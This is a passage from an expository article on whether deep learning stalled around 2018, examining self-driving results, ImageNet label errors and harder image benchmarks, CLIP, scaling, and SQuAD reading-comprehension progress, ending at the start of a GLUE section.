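Piekniewski called the failures of self-driving cars "by far the biggest blow" to deep learning. California's test reports for 2017 showed that Nvidia's car could not go ten miles without a disengagement, when the human driver has to take over. Tesla had not delivered the coast-to-coast autonomous drive it had promised, and an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Critics objected that he had left out Waymo, widely seen as the leader. He answered that Waymo tested cars without safety drivers only on quiet streets, at up to 25 miles an hour, where staff could monitor them remotely.

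Self-driving cars were also the main evidence in Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, published in August 2018. The magazine reported that critics such as Piekniewski thought deep learning had slowed in recent years. It also quoted Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, who estimated that companies would have to cut safety drivers' interventions by more than 60% every year to launch autonomous cars in the early 2020s. He didn't believe progress was close to that rate. Popular Science put the actual reduction at 20% in some years and below 10% in others. After three years, cuts of 60% a year would leave about 6% of the interventions, while cuts of 20% a year would leave about half.

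A benchmark ceiling can't explain these results, because the cars still needed human help so often. But a 20% improvement in a year is slow only compared with what companies had promised, so the figures are better evidence of unrealistic deadlines than of a halt in progress. They are also hard to attribute to deep learning alone, because a self-driving car depends on many other components. Piekniewski himself saw the Uber crash as a general failure of system design.

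### How widely people shared the view

Marcus's paper drew replies within days. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher and former chair of the NIPS conference, called it disappointing in a series of tweets. He argued that deep learning translated languages better than any earlier system built on hand-written symbolic rules, as Synced reported. He also objected to Marcus's description of ImageNet as a "very finite" world, because it had 1,000 categories, according to The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works*. LeCun agreed with Dietterich. These replies show that Marcus had given deep learning's successes little space, but they don't explain how deep learning would overcome the weaknesses he listed.

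In a thread on the forum Tildes about Piekniewski's post, *AI winter is well on its way*, one commenter agreed that the public expected too much in the next five years but thought deep learning was nowhere near its limits. Another, who worked in the field, considered both the enthusiasts and the pessimists too extreme and expected deep learning to become a mature technology that the media found boring.

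None of these writers surveyed researchers, so the share of the field that believed in a plateau is unknown. The idea did reach a large audience. In *AI winter*, an October update, Piekniewski (2018) reported that the original post had received nearly a quarter of a million views and that Bloomberg, Forbes and the BBC were among the outlets that had picked it up. VentureBeat (2018) republished it in edited form. The update also quoted a tweet, liked by more than 1,300 people, in which Chollet called the rate of progress the slowest in five years, even though about 100 times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014. These views and likes show interest in the idea, but many readers may have disagreed with it.

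Three pioneers of deep learning may have held a milder version of the view. Synced reported that Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had agreed at a Montreal conference in October 2017 that research was no longer advancing quickly. The article does not quote them or give their reasons, and LeCun's reply to Marcus three months later suggests that he did not expect deep learning to hit a wall.

Optimism was probably still more common. Language Log's *All problems are not solved* described some people's impression that deep learning had left only further applications to work out, and named Marcus's paper as one of several that challenged it. Piekniewski also saw himself as going against the prevailing mood. He conceded that the hype was as strong as ever, and noted in October that tickets for that year's NIPS conference had sold out within minutes.

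In the same update he wrote that, as far as he knew, AI systems still had not solved Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game they had long failed at. Days later he added a correction saying that OpenAI had solved it with a program rewarded for seeking out situations it could not predict.

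## What harder image tests showed after 2017

From 2019, researchers rechecked ImageNet's labels to find out how close classifiers were to the benchmark's ceiling, and built new tests to find out whether they were getting better at recognising other pictures. The ImageNet scores that Piekniewski relied on could not show either.

After the contest ended, researchers usually reported top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs whose labels are public. The record rose from about 83% at the start of 2018 to about 91% in 2021.

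### Wrong and ambiguous labels

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) traced many apparent errors to how ImageNet's creators collected labels. Workers only had to say whether one proposed class at a time was present, so a feather boa could be labeled "quill" if nobody suggested "feather boa". A few pairs of classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", mean the same thing.

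Having a single label per image is also a problem, because about a fifth of the validation photographs show objects from more than one class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that annotators' choice of the main object differed from the label in nearly a third of these photographs. On those figures, roughly 6% of all the labels name something other than what people see as the main object.

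Beyer and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set. They used six image classifiers to suggest possible labels and kept the original label wherever all six agreed with it. Five crowdworkers then judged each suggested label for the remaining 24,889 images. An image could end up with several labels, and the team excluded the 3,163 images that ended up with none. ReaL accuracy, the score on the new labels, is the share of images for which a system's first guess matches any of the image's labels.

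Recent progress looked smaller on the ReaL labels. Among the weaker half of the networks tested, each point gained on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points in ReaL accuracy, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. Part of the difference came from networks learning the labellers' habits. For example, a photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor and a keyboard. A system that picked one of the valid labels at random would match ImageNet's label for such photographs about 30% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time.

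The strongest networks' predictions matched the new labels more often than the original labels did, which suggested to Beyer and colleagues that the original labels were nearing the end of their usefulness. They thought researchers could still measure progress using the same photographs with the new labels.

Crowdworkers struggle to tell similar animals apart, so Shankar and colleagues (2020) used experts. They collected the answers of 70 models on 20,000 validation images, and three experts decided which answers were valid, according to *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022). Their score, multi-label accuracy, leaves out images with problematic labels and averages over the classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) follows the same procedure but also accepts answers that the experts marked as unclear. The best human participant,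 tested on 1,000 of the images, scored 97.3%.

Vasudevan and colleagues then reviewed every remaining mistake of ViT-3B, a network with three billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. Five reviewers examined its 676 apparent mistakes on the 20,000 images. In one case they identified a city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and concluded that the network was right to call a plain yellow car a taxi. They decided that 298 of the 676, or 44%, were acceptable answers, unclear cases, or the result of faulty labels. With the other 378 counted as errors, ViT-3B had a multi-label accuracy of 97.9%. Greedy Soups, a stronger system with a top-1 accuracy of 90.9%, reached 98.6% after the same kind of review.

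These figures give a rough estimate of the highest ImageNet score that better recognition could produce. Greedy Soups missed ImageNet's label on 9.1% of the images, but by the corrected labels it was wrong on only about 1.4%. A system that fixed all of those errors and changed nothing else would therefore score about 92.3%. The two percentages come from slightly different sets of images, and a system could score higher by learning more of the labellers' habits. But better recognition could have raised the 2021 record of about 91% by little more than one percentage point, so Vanessa Parli's view that no further improvement was possible was nearly right.

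Top-1 accuracy also hid some of the last improvements. Greedy Soups made 13% fewer top-1 errors than ViT-3B, but 34% fewer real errors (249 instead of 378). It gained 1.4 percentage points in top-1 accuracy and 0.7 on the corrected labels. That ratio of 0.5 is close to the 0.51 that Beyer and colleagues found. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports a similar ratio of 0.58 across 57 top-performing networks.

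On the 1,000 images that people had also labelled, Greedy Soups scored 98.6% and the best person 97.4% on the updated labels. The gap is about 12 images, roughly twice what chance would typically produce. The person scored 95.4% on animals and other organisms, compared with the network's 98.4%, and did about equally well on objects. Still, the reviewers classed about 36% of the network's remaining mistakes as major, meaning that someone who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong.

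### New photographs of the same classes

Piekniewski had suspected that researchers had gradually tuned their systems to the old test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the process that had produced the validation set. They collected Flickr photographs uploaded in roughly the same years, had crowdworkers check them under the original instructions, and sampled 10,000 for a new test set, which became known as ImageNetV2.

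Almost every network lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy. PNASNet, the best of them, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. The older AlexNet lost 12.5 points, more than PNASNet's 10.7, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. This suggests that tuning to the old images did not cause the drop. The newest networks came after more years of tuning, so they should have lost the most if it had.

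Recht and colleagues concluded that their photographs were slightly harder than the originals. When they kept only the easiest candidates, models scored almost as high as on the original test. Another group later estimated that most of the drop in scores came from a statistical bias in how Recht's team had selected the photographs, and that correcting for it left a drop of about 3.6 points. Ambiguous labels lowered the new scores too. Vasudevan and colleagues checked 100 of ViT-3B's apparent errors on ImageNetV2 and found that 47 were correct answers or came from problematic labels.

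Accuracy on the new test showed no sign of a plateau. Recht and colleagues found that each percentage point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and wrote that there were "no diminishing returns". That conclusion depends somewhat on how the gains are measured. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose more on the new test than on the old in percentage points (28.2 versus 26.4), but less in log-odds (1.20 versus 1.32).

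PNASNet made 21% fewer errors than ResNet-152 on the old photographs and 16% fewer on the new ones, which nobody could have tuned the networks to. So networks did improve during the years in which Chollet saw diminishing returns. They improved more slowly than from 2012 to 2015, so he had a point about the pace.

### Odd angles, hard photographs and drawings

ImageNetV2 was meant to resemble ImageNet as closely as possible, but other researchers deliberately changed the kind of picture. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) argued in *ObjectNet* that photographs found online show objects in typical places and positions, which lets a network guess from the background. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with instructions that randomised the object's rotation, background and camera viewpoint. The 50,000 pictures cover 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet. The licence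 forbids training on the pictures.

On the classes the two tests share, networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on the harder test than on ImageNet. Newer networks did better than older ones on both tests, but the gap between the two scores stayed large.

Part of this drop came from clutter. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew boxes around the target objects in 18,574 images and tested six networks on the boxed areas alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the full images, and on bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. Borji estimated that boxes would still leave a gap of at least 15 points, but his full-image scores were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues, so the two studies are only roughly comparable. People scored about 95% in a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues, but they had a different task, naming objects in whole scenes.

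*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 ordinary photographs chosen to fool image classifiers. The researchers downloaded pictures from 200 ImageNet classes, removed every picture that a ResNet-50 network classified correctly, and picked clear images from the rest by hand. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures.

A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2% of the test images right and ResNet-152 got 6.1%, although such networks usually score 90% or more on normal pictures of the same classes. The researchers estimated their own accuracy at about 90%. These drops are a poor measure of how often a network fails in general, because the test contains only images that a similar network had already failed on. But they show that different networks share the same weaknesses, since even DeiT-base, which has a completely different design,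 scored only 28.2%.

ImageNet-R tests whether a network can recognise objects depicted as cartoons, paintings, toys or embroidery. ImageNet's creators had told their annotators to accept only photographs, so Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 30,000 such renditions of 200 classes. ResNet-50 was wrong on 7.9% of ordinary photographs from these classes and on 63.9% of the renditions. The larger ResNet-152 was wrong on 6.8% and 58.7%, an improvement of only 1.1 points on photographs but 5.2 on renditions.

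### Why CLIP gained nothing on one test and a great deal on others

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them online. For each picture in training, it had to pick the matching text from 32,768 candidates. It can classify pictures without further training. To separate dogs from cats, for instance, a user supplies the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the better match for each picture. Testing a model this way, without training examples from the benchmark, is called zero-shot evaluation.

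*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and compared it with ResNet-101, a 2015 design trained on ImageNet. The table gives top-1 accuracy for both. ImageNet Sketch contains drawings of ImageNet's classes.

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
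| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

ImageNet scores alone showed no improvement in six years. The two models' scores matched because ResNet-101 had an advantage on ImageNet that it lost elsewhere. It had trained on 1.28 million photographs from the same source as the test images, labelled by the same process, so it could learn which backgrounds, textures and labelling habits went with each class. OpenAI's *CLIP* compares this to a student who passes an exam by studying only past years' questions. The ceiling doesn't explain the matching scores, since both models were about 16 points below it.

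OpenAI tested the explanation by keeping CLIP's visual features and fitting a simple classifier to them with ImageNet's training photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain the researchers equated to about three years of progress in the record. Average accuracy on seven other tests fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, the test most like ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. A large gain on one benchmark can therefore occur without any gain in general recognition.

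For ordinary networks, accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on the shifted tests fairly well. Researchers call any accuracy beyond that prediction effective robustness. CLIP had a lot of effective robustness when used zero-shot, but lost most of it as it was trained on more ImageNet examples. However, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP-type models kept a significant part of their robustness after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

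The variety of CLIP's training images turned out to matter more for its robustness than the text paired with them. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) trained CLIP-style models on ImageNet photographs with their original captions. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs, and far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

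The comparison between CLIP and ResNet-101 has limits, because they differ in design, data and training method at once. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) makes the same point about CLIP and residual networks in general, and treats such comparisons as comparisons of whole systems. The ImageNet-A figure also exaggerates the gap, because its images were selected from ones that a network similar to ResNet-101 got wrong. Drawings and cartoons like those in ImageNet-R are common online, where CLIP's training images came from, so they were much more familiar to CLIP than to a network trained only on photographs.

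### Whether scale had stopped paying

Piekniewski claimed that image classifiers had saturated at about 100 times AlexNet's compute. Most of the models that later raised the top-1 record were larger than the networks he discussed, and they trained on far more images.

| Model | Year | Training images beyond ImageNet | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 2018 | None | 82.9% |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on Instagram | 2018 | About 1 billion, with hashtags | 85.4% |
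| BiT-L | 2019 | 300 million, labelled | 87.5% |
| Noisy Student | 2020 | 300 million, unlabelled | 88.4% |
| ViT-G | 2021 | 3 billion, labelled | 90.5% |
| CoCa | 2022 | Several billion, labelled or captioned | 91.0% |

BiT-L is a very large residual network. In Noisy Student, one network labels new pictures, and a larger one then learns from those labels. ViT-G is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. CoCa combines a vision transformer with training on captions.

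From PNASNet to CoCa, the ImageNet error rate fell 47%, from 17.1% to 9.0%. Some of that drop came from models learning the labellers' habits, as Beyer and colleagues showed for BiT-L and Noisy Student. But both models also made large gains on harder tests. BiT-L scored 58.7% on ObjectNet, where ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. Noisy Student scored 83.7% on ImageNet-A, more than CLIP did a year later and about three times the score of DeiT-base, which was trained only on ImageNet.

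CLIP tests the claim about compute more directly. OpenAI trained the best version of CLIP on 256 graphics processors for two weeks. If they ran at a third of their peak speed, as OpenAI assumed in its earlier estimates, training used about 150 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 25,000 times AlexNet's compute. Yet the model's zero-shot ImageNet score was no better than ResNet-101's, so by that score alone, the compute gained nothing. Piekniewski had made the same kind of comparison with Xception. On ObjectNet, however, the same CLIP model was right more than twice as often as ResNet-101.

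Scaling up still improved results in 2018, although other changes helped too. *Natural Adversarial Examples* reports that training a ResNet-50 on about ten times as much labelled data, without making the network larger, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 11.4%. On ImageNet-R, the same change lowered the error rate by only 1.1 points. Better designs sometimes helped more than extra data. A redesigned network about the size of ResNet-50 scored 14.6% on ImageNet-A with no extra data, and a larger version scored 22.4%.

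These results support Piekniewski's argument that bigger networks need much more data. They don't test his narrower claim about an AlexNet 1,000 times bigger, because none of these models has AlexNet's design or comes close to that size.

### What the sceptics got right

The critics of 2017 and 2018 were right that ImageNet scores overstated how well networks recognised objects. A network that correctly identified three out of four ImageNet photographs identified only one in three from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects that people placed at unusual angles in their homes. The ObjectNet results also support Hinton's warning about new viewpoints, since the models that did much better were trained on far more pictures.

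Marcus's complaint that networks do well only on cases like their training data also applied to CLIP. The model read printed text well, but it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a very easy old benchmark, which is worse than a simple statistical method applied to the raw pixels. OpenAI's researchers found almost no pictures like these digits in the training data. They wrote in the CLIP paper that the model "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization" and instead relies on training on almost everything to avoid it.

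CLIP's improvements were also uneven. According to *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), its advantage over standard networks was mostly confined to natural changes like those in the table above. It generally did no better against other changes, such as deliberate attacks on an image. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, networks trained to classify North American shopfronts made about twice as many errors on French ones, and none of the training methods the paper tested helped much. *ImageNet-X* (2022) labeled ImageNet's validation pictures by pose, lighting, texture and other factors, and found that networks made surprisingly similar kinds of mistakes across designs and amounts of training data.

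Models did not need less data either. CLIP processed 12.8 billion pictures during training, counting repeats, which would take 405 years to view at one per second. OpenAI also asked five people to identify 37 breeds of cat and dog. Their accuracy averaged 54% with no example pictures and 76% after seeing one picture of each breed. CLIP scored 93.5% without examples, but it could not learn as much from one picture as they did.

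Despite these weaknesses, later models gained tens of points on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

### The tests in 2025 and 2026

The harder tests now leave much less room for improvement too. In 2022, CoCa scored 82.7% on ObjectNet, 90.2% on ImageNet-A and 96.5% on ImageNet-R, all zero-shot. In 2025, Meta's Perception Encoder, another model that learns from images and text, reached 88.2% on ObjectNet and 92.6% on ImageNet-A. Estimates of human accuracy are about 95% on ObjectNet and 90% on ImageNet-A, but they are too rough to establish the highest achievable score on either test.

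Scores on ImageNetV2 have risen less. Perception Encoder scored 80.2% on it and 85.4% on ImageNet, both zero-shot. ImageNetV2 copies ImageNet's style and its use of a single label per picture, so a model can recognise the pictures correctly and still lose many points.

Vasudevan and colleagues tried to build a test without that problem. ImageNet-M consists of 68 validation images on which at least three of four leading models had made major errors. Reviewers had checked the labels thoroughly, and the researchers believed that a future model could classify all the images correctly. A fine-tuned CoCa got 42 right. Many networks, some as old as AlexNet, got between 10 and 25, while ViT-3B got none because the reviewers had drawn the images from its mistakes. Because ImageNet-M has so few images and they were chosen from model errors, it is better for inspecting particular failures than for ranking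 models.

Researchers still use the older sets to measure how much accuracy a model loses when the pictures change. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models' accuracy on ImageNet-R and on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. It also used ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the validation images at five levels of severity. Models that score almost the same on the undamaged photographs can still differ in how much accuracy they lose.

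## SQuAD reading comprehension from 2016 to 2019

In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba passed the human score on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. A harder second version was out by June, about five months later, whereas the harder image tests appeared two years after the last ImageNet contest. A strong system scored almost 20 points lower on the second version of SQuAD than on the first. Other systems reached the human score on the new version in March 2019.

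### How the test works

Each SQuAD question comes with a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the system has to mark the words in the paragraph that answer it. For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the answer is the word "gravity" in a sentence about water vapour that falls under gravity.

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built SQuAD from 536 Wikipedia articles, which they sampled from the 10,000 that ranked highest by the links between pages. Crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions, up to five on each paragraph, and highlighted the answers. The researchers encouraged them to use their own words and disabled copying from the paragraph. For the questions in the development and test sets, at least two more workers marked their own answers. The test set is secret, so developers send their systems to Stanford, which runs them.

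SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the share of questions on which the system's answer is identical to one of the workers' answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. For a single answer it is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the system included. Each question counts with its best-matching reference answer, and the final score is the average over all questions.

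Suppose a system answers "monsoon trough" and the only reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough". The exact match score is 0. Both of the system's words are in the reference, so precision is 1. The reference has four words under SQuAD's scoring, which ignores "the", and the system found two of them, so recall is 0.5. The F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

### Scores from 2016 to 2019

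Rajpurkar and colleagues' baseline, a statistical model that weighed features of the words and grammar, scored 40.4% on exact match and 51.0 on F1. Neural networks did much better within months. The next table gives some of the leading results on version 1.1 of the dataset, from Stanford University's leaderboard. Most are from ensembles, which combine the answers of several models.

| Date | System | Exact match | F1 |
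|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Match-LSTM, Singapore Management University | 60.5% | 70.7 |
| November 2016 | Dynamic Coattention Networks, Salesforce | 71.6% | 80.4 |
| March 2017 | ReasoNet, Microsoft | 75.0% | 82.6 |
| November 2017 | BiDAF + Self Attention + ELMo, Allen Institute | 81.0% | 87.4 |
| 3 January 2018 | r-net+, Microsoft | 82.65% | 88.5 |
| 5 January 2018 | SLQA+, Alibaba | 82.44% | 88.6 |
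| 26 September 2018 | nlnet, Microsoft | 86.0% | 91.7 |
| 5 October 2018 | BERT, Google | 87.4% | 93.2 |
| May 2019 | XLNet, Google and Carnegie Mellon | 89.9% | 95.1 |
| – | Crowdworkers | 82.3% | 91.2 |

The exact-match score rose by 9.4 percentage points from November 2016 to November 2017, and by 6.4 points in the next eleven months. Each gain removed about a third of the remaining mismatches, so progress slowed in percentage points but not in relative error reduction.

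The January 2018 systems only narrowly beat the human exact-match score. Microsoft's lead of 0.35 points was equivalent to 33 of the 9,533 test questions, and Alibaba's lead to 13. Choosing a different sample of questions would typically change a score by about 0.4 points. Humans also still scored higher on F1 until late September.

### Why the human score was low

The human score compares one crowdworker's answer to each question with the other workers' answers, so it measures how consistently people choose the same words. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that most mismatches came from including or leaving out inessential words, as in the monsoon example, and few from real disagreement. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) gives another example, in which one worker located the Scottish Parliament in "Edinburgh" and two others in the "Scottish Parliament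 building". The workers also had little reason to take care, since they were paid about six cents per answer and advised to spend about 24 seconds on each.

People who prepare for the test score higher than the crowdworkers. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) took it after each working through 500 practice questions and comparing their answers with the official ones. Their average F1 was 95.1, about four points above the crowdworkers. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival reading test, used a different method and reports a human F1 of only 80.7 on SQuAD. The date on which machines "beat humans" therefore depends heavily on which human score is used.

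| Human baseline | F1 | First listed system to match or beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured for *NewsQA* | 80.7 | January 2017 |
| Official crowdworkers | 91.2 | September 2018 |
| Researchers with practice | 95.1 | May 2019 |

### One misleading sentence

Months before any system passed the official human score, Jia and Liang (2017) showed in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* how easily the systems could be misled. They took 1,000 SQuAD questions and ended each accompanying paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. Marcus cited the experiment in his critique of deep learning.

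A program changed some of the question's words, chose a false answer of the right type, and combined the altered question and false answer into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and discarded any sentence that contradicted the true answer. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the procedure produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." A careful reader would ignore the added sentence, which did not change the correct answer.

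When Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage, the average F1 of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. That is a worst case, because they tried up to five versions of each sentence and counted the one that lowered a system's score the most. With one version picked at random, the systems' average fell about 29 points, to about 47, while people's F1 fell about three points, from 92.6 to 89.2.

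These results show that the systems were brittle, but also that they had made real progress. From the simple statistical baseline to the best neural system in the experiment, F1 rose by 31 points on the original paragraphs and by 19 points on paragraphs with a random distractor, so the ordinary scores overstated the improvement.

### The headlines of January 2018

News reports mostly ignored such weaknesses. Bloomberg's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported that Alibaba's system had answered more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, about ten times the size of the test set. CNN wrote that computers "are getting better than humans at reading", a claim that Full Fact rejected. Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, said machines could now answer objective questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy, according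 to Valley News.

Researchers objected that the task was much narrower than reading. Every answer was a phrase in the paragraph, so a system could often find it by matching words and looking for the right type of phrase, such as a date for a "when" question. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the result a large step for the companies' marketing "but a small step for humankind". Stephen Merity, a language researcher at Salesforce, thought it was an "amazing achievement" but said it was "madness" to call the systems superhuman. He pointed out that they could not signal when a paragraph lacked the answer.

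*AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (O'Brien, 2018) reported that Microsoft's system named the wrong player when asked which Carolina Panthers player had made the most interceptions in 2015. The paragraph gave totals for both that player and the correct one, but the system failed to work out that seven is more than four.

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told O'Brien that machines could match people on a test like this but not exceed them, because people define what counts as correct. The score does measure agreement with people, but a system can agree with the group more often than any one member does by learning which phrasing most of them prefer. That helps explain how later systems scored more than seven points above humans on exact match.

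The critics in these reports disagreed with the companies and the headlines about what the near-human scores meant, but none took them as a sign that progress had stalled. Even Marcus, who was arguing that same month that deep learning might be approaching a wall, made a different complaint about SQuAD. In a tweet quoted by The Next Web, he wrote that the test showed machines could highlight relevant passages but did not show understanding. Some researchers had seen the rapid gains as a reason for harder tests as early as November 2016, when *NewsQA* proposed one.

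### Questions with no answer

SQuAD's creators soon addressed Merity's objection. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which combines the old questions with 53,775 new ones that the paragraph does not answer. The paper attributes the earlier weaknesses partly to the guarantee that every question had an answer, because a system could pick the phrase that seemed most related to the question without checking that it was a real answer.

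For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote questions that were about a paragraph but couldn't be answered from it, and that had a tempting wrong answer in the text. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of certain whales, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, which the text never gives, and a careless reader might offer the name of the act. A system earns full marks on such a question for declining to answer and none otherwise. About half of the test questions are unanswerable.

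The strongest model the researchers tested, DocQA with ELMo pretrained word representations, had an F1 of 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. It scored only 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, even though they had retrained it with unanswerable questions. That was closer to the 48.9 a program would get by declining every question than to the human score of 89.5.

Carefully written unanswerable questions were harder than automatically generated ones. The same design scored at least 15 points higher when the researchers made the questions by editing existing ones or pairing them with the wrong paragraph.

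"Know What You Don't Know", the 2018 paper that introduced SQuAD 2.0, also measured the human score differently. An average of 4.8 workers answered each question, and the majority's answer counted. The paper acknowledged that the old method, which used one person's answers, had probably underestimated human performance.

### BERT and the return to human level

The largest single advance on SQuAD 2.0 came from BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in autumn 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained the model on 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They hid some of the words and trained the network to predict the originals at 15% of positions, using the text on both sides. This text needed no human labels because the original words served as the answers. The network also learned to judge whether one passage followed another. BERT is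 a transformer, a type of network in which each word's representation can draw directly on every other word in the input.

Fine-tuning then adapted the network to SQuAD. For each word i in the paragraph, BERT produces a list of numbers, Tᵢ. Devlin and colleagues added two lists of the same length, S and E, which the network learns from the SQuAD training questions. The score for an answer that runs from word i to word j is

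S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The system picks the span with the highest score. For SQuAD 2.0, it also computes a "no answer" score in the same way from a marker at the start of the input, and it answers only if the best span beats that score by a set margin. The researchers chose the margin that worked best on the development set.

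Using the text on both sides of each word made a large difference. A smaller version of BERT reached an F1 of 87.9 on the SQuAD 1.1 development set, but only 77.8 when it was restricted to the text on the left of each word. BERT also set records on the sentence tasks of the GLUE benchmark.

Stanford University's leaderboard dates the recovery on SQuAD 2.0:

| Date | System | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2018 | DocQA with ELMo | 66.3 |
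| 13 September 2018 | nlnet, Microsoft | 77.1 |
| 5 November 2018 | F-Net, Kangwon National University | 78.0 |
| 8 November 2018 | BERT, Google | 83.1 |
| 20 March 2019 | BERT + DAE + AoA, HIT and iFLYTEK | 89.47 |
| 18 September 2019 | ALBERT, Google and TTIC | 92.2 |

The March 2019 system only just passed the human F1 of 89.45, but it was the first to beat the human scores on both measures. Systems without BERT closed about half of the original 23.2-point gap in five months, BERT itself closed another five points, and systems built on BERT closed the rest. If reading systems had stalled when SQuAD 1.1 began to saturate, scores on the new test should have stayed in the sixties.

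Label errors also limit scores on SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the questions labeled unanswerable and found that seven did have an answer. If that rate holds for the whole test, a perfect reader would lose about three points to faulty labels alone. The highest F1 on the leaderboard, 93.2, dates from June 2021.

### Whether the gains carried over to other texts

Systems could also have improved by adapting to the SQuAD test set or to the style of Wikipedia. To check, Miller and colleagues built four new test sets using the original procedure and ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard on them. On new Wikipedia paragraphs, the best system and the researchers both lost 2.7 points, and the researchers found no sign that years of reusing the old test had inflated its scores.

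The systems did worse on other kinds of text, losing an average of 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews. The researchers lost at most 3.0 points on each. The critics were therefore right that a human-level score on Wikipedia passages did not mean human-level reading in general.

But systems were improving on these texts too. The design that scored 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0 had an F1 of 69.2 on the Amazon reviews, 23 points below the researchers. A version of XLNet submitted in August 2019 scored 85.7, six points below them.

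## GLUE and SuperGLUE from 2018 to 2021

When BERT narrowed the gap on SQuAD 2.0 in autumn 2018, it also set a record on GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. A GLUE score averages results on nine tasks, while SQuAD measures one skill. GLUE appeared in April 2018, and by July 2019 the best system had passed its human baseline. Its successor, SuperGLUE, appeared in May 2019, and systems passed its human baseline at the end of 2020. Several models have scores on both GLUE and SuperGLUE, so readers can compare how much of the same improvement showed on each.

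### Nine tasks and one score

Each GLUE item is a sentence or a pair of sentences that the system must label or, in one task, rate. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled GLUE's tasks from existing datasets that language researchers already considered challenging.

| Task | What the system decides | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 |
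| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 |
| MNLI | Whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 |
| QNLI | Whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question | 105,000 |
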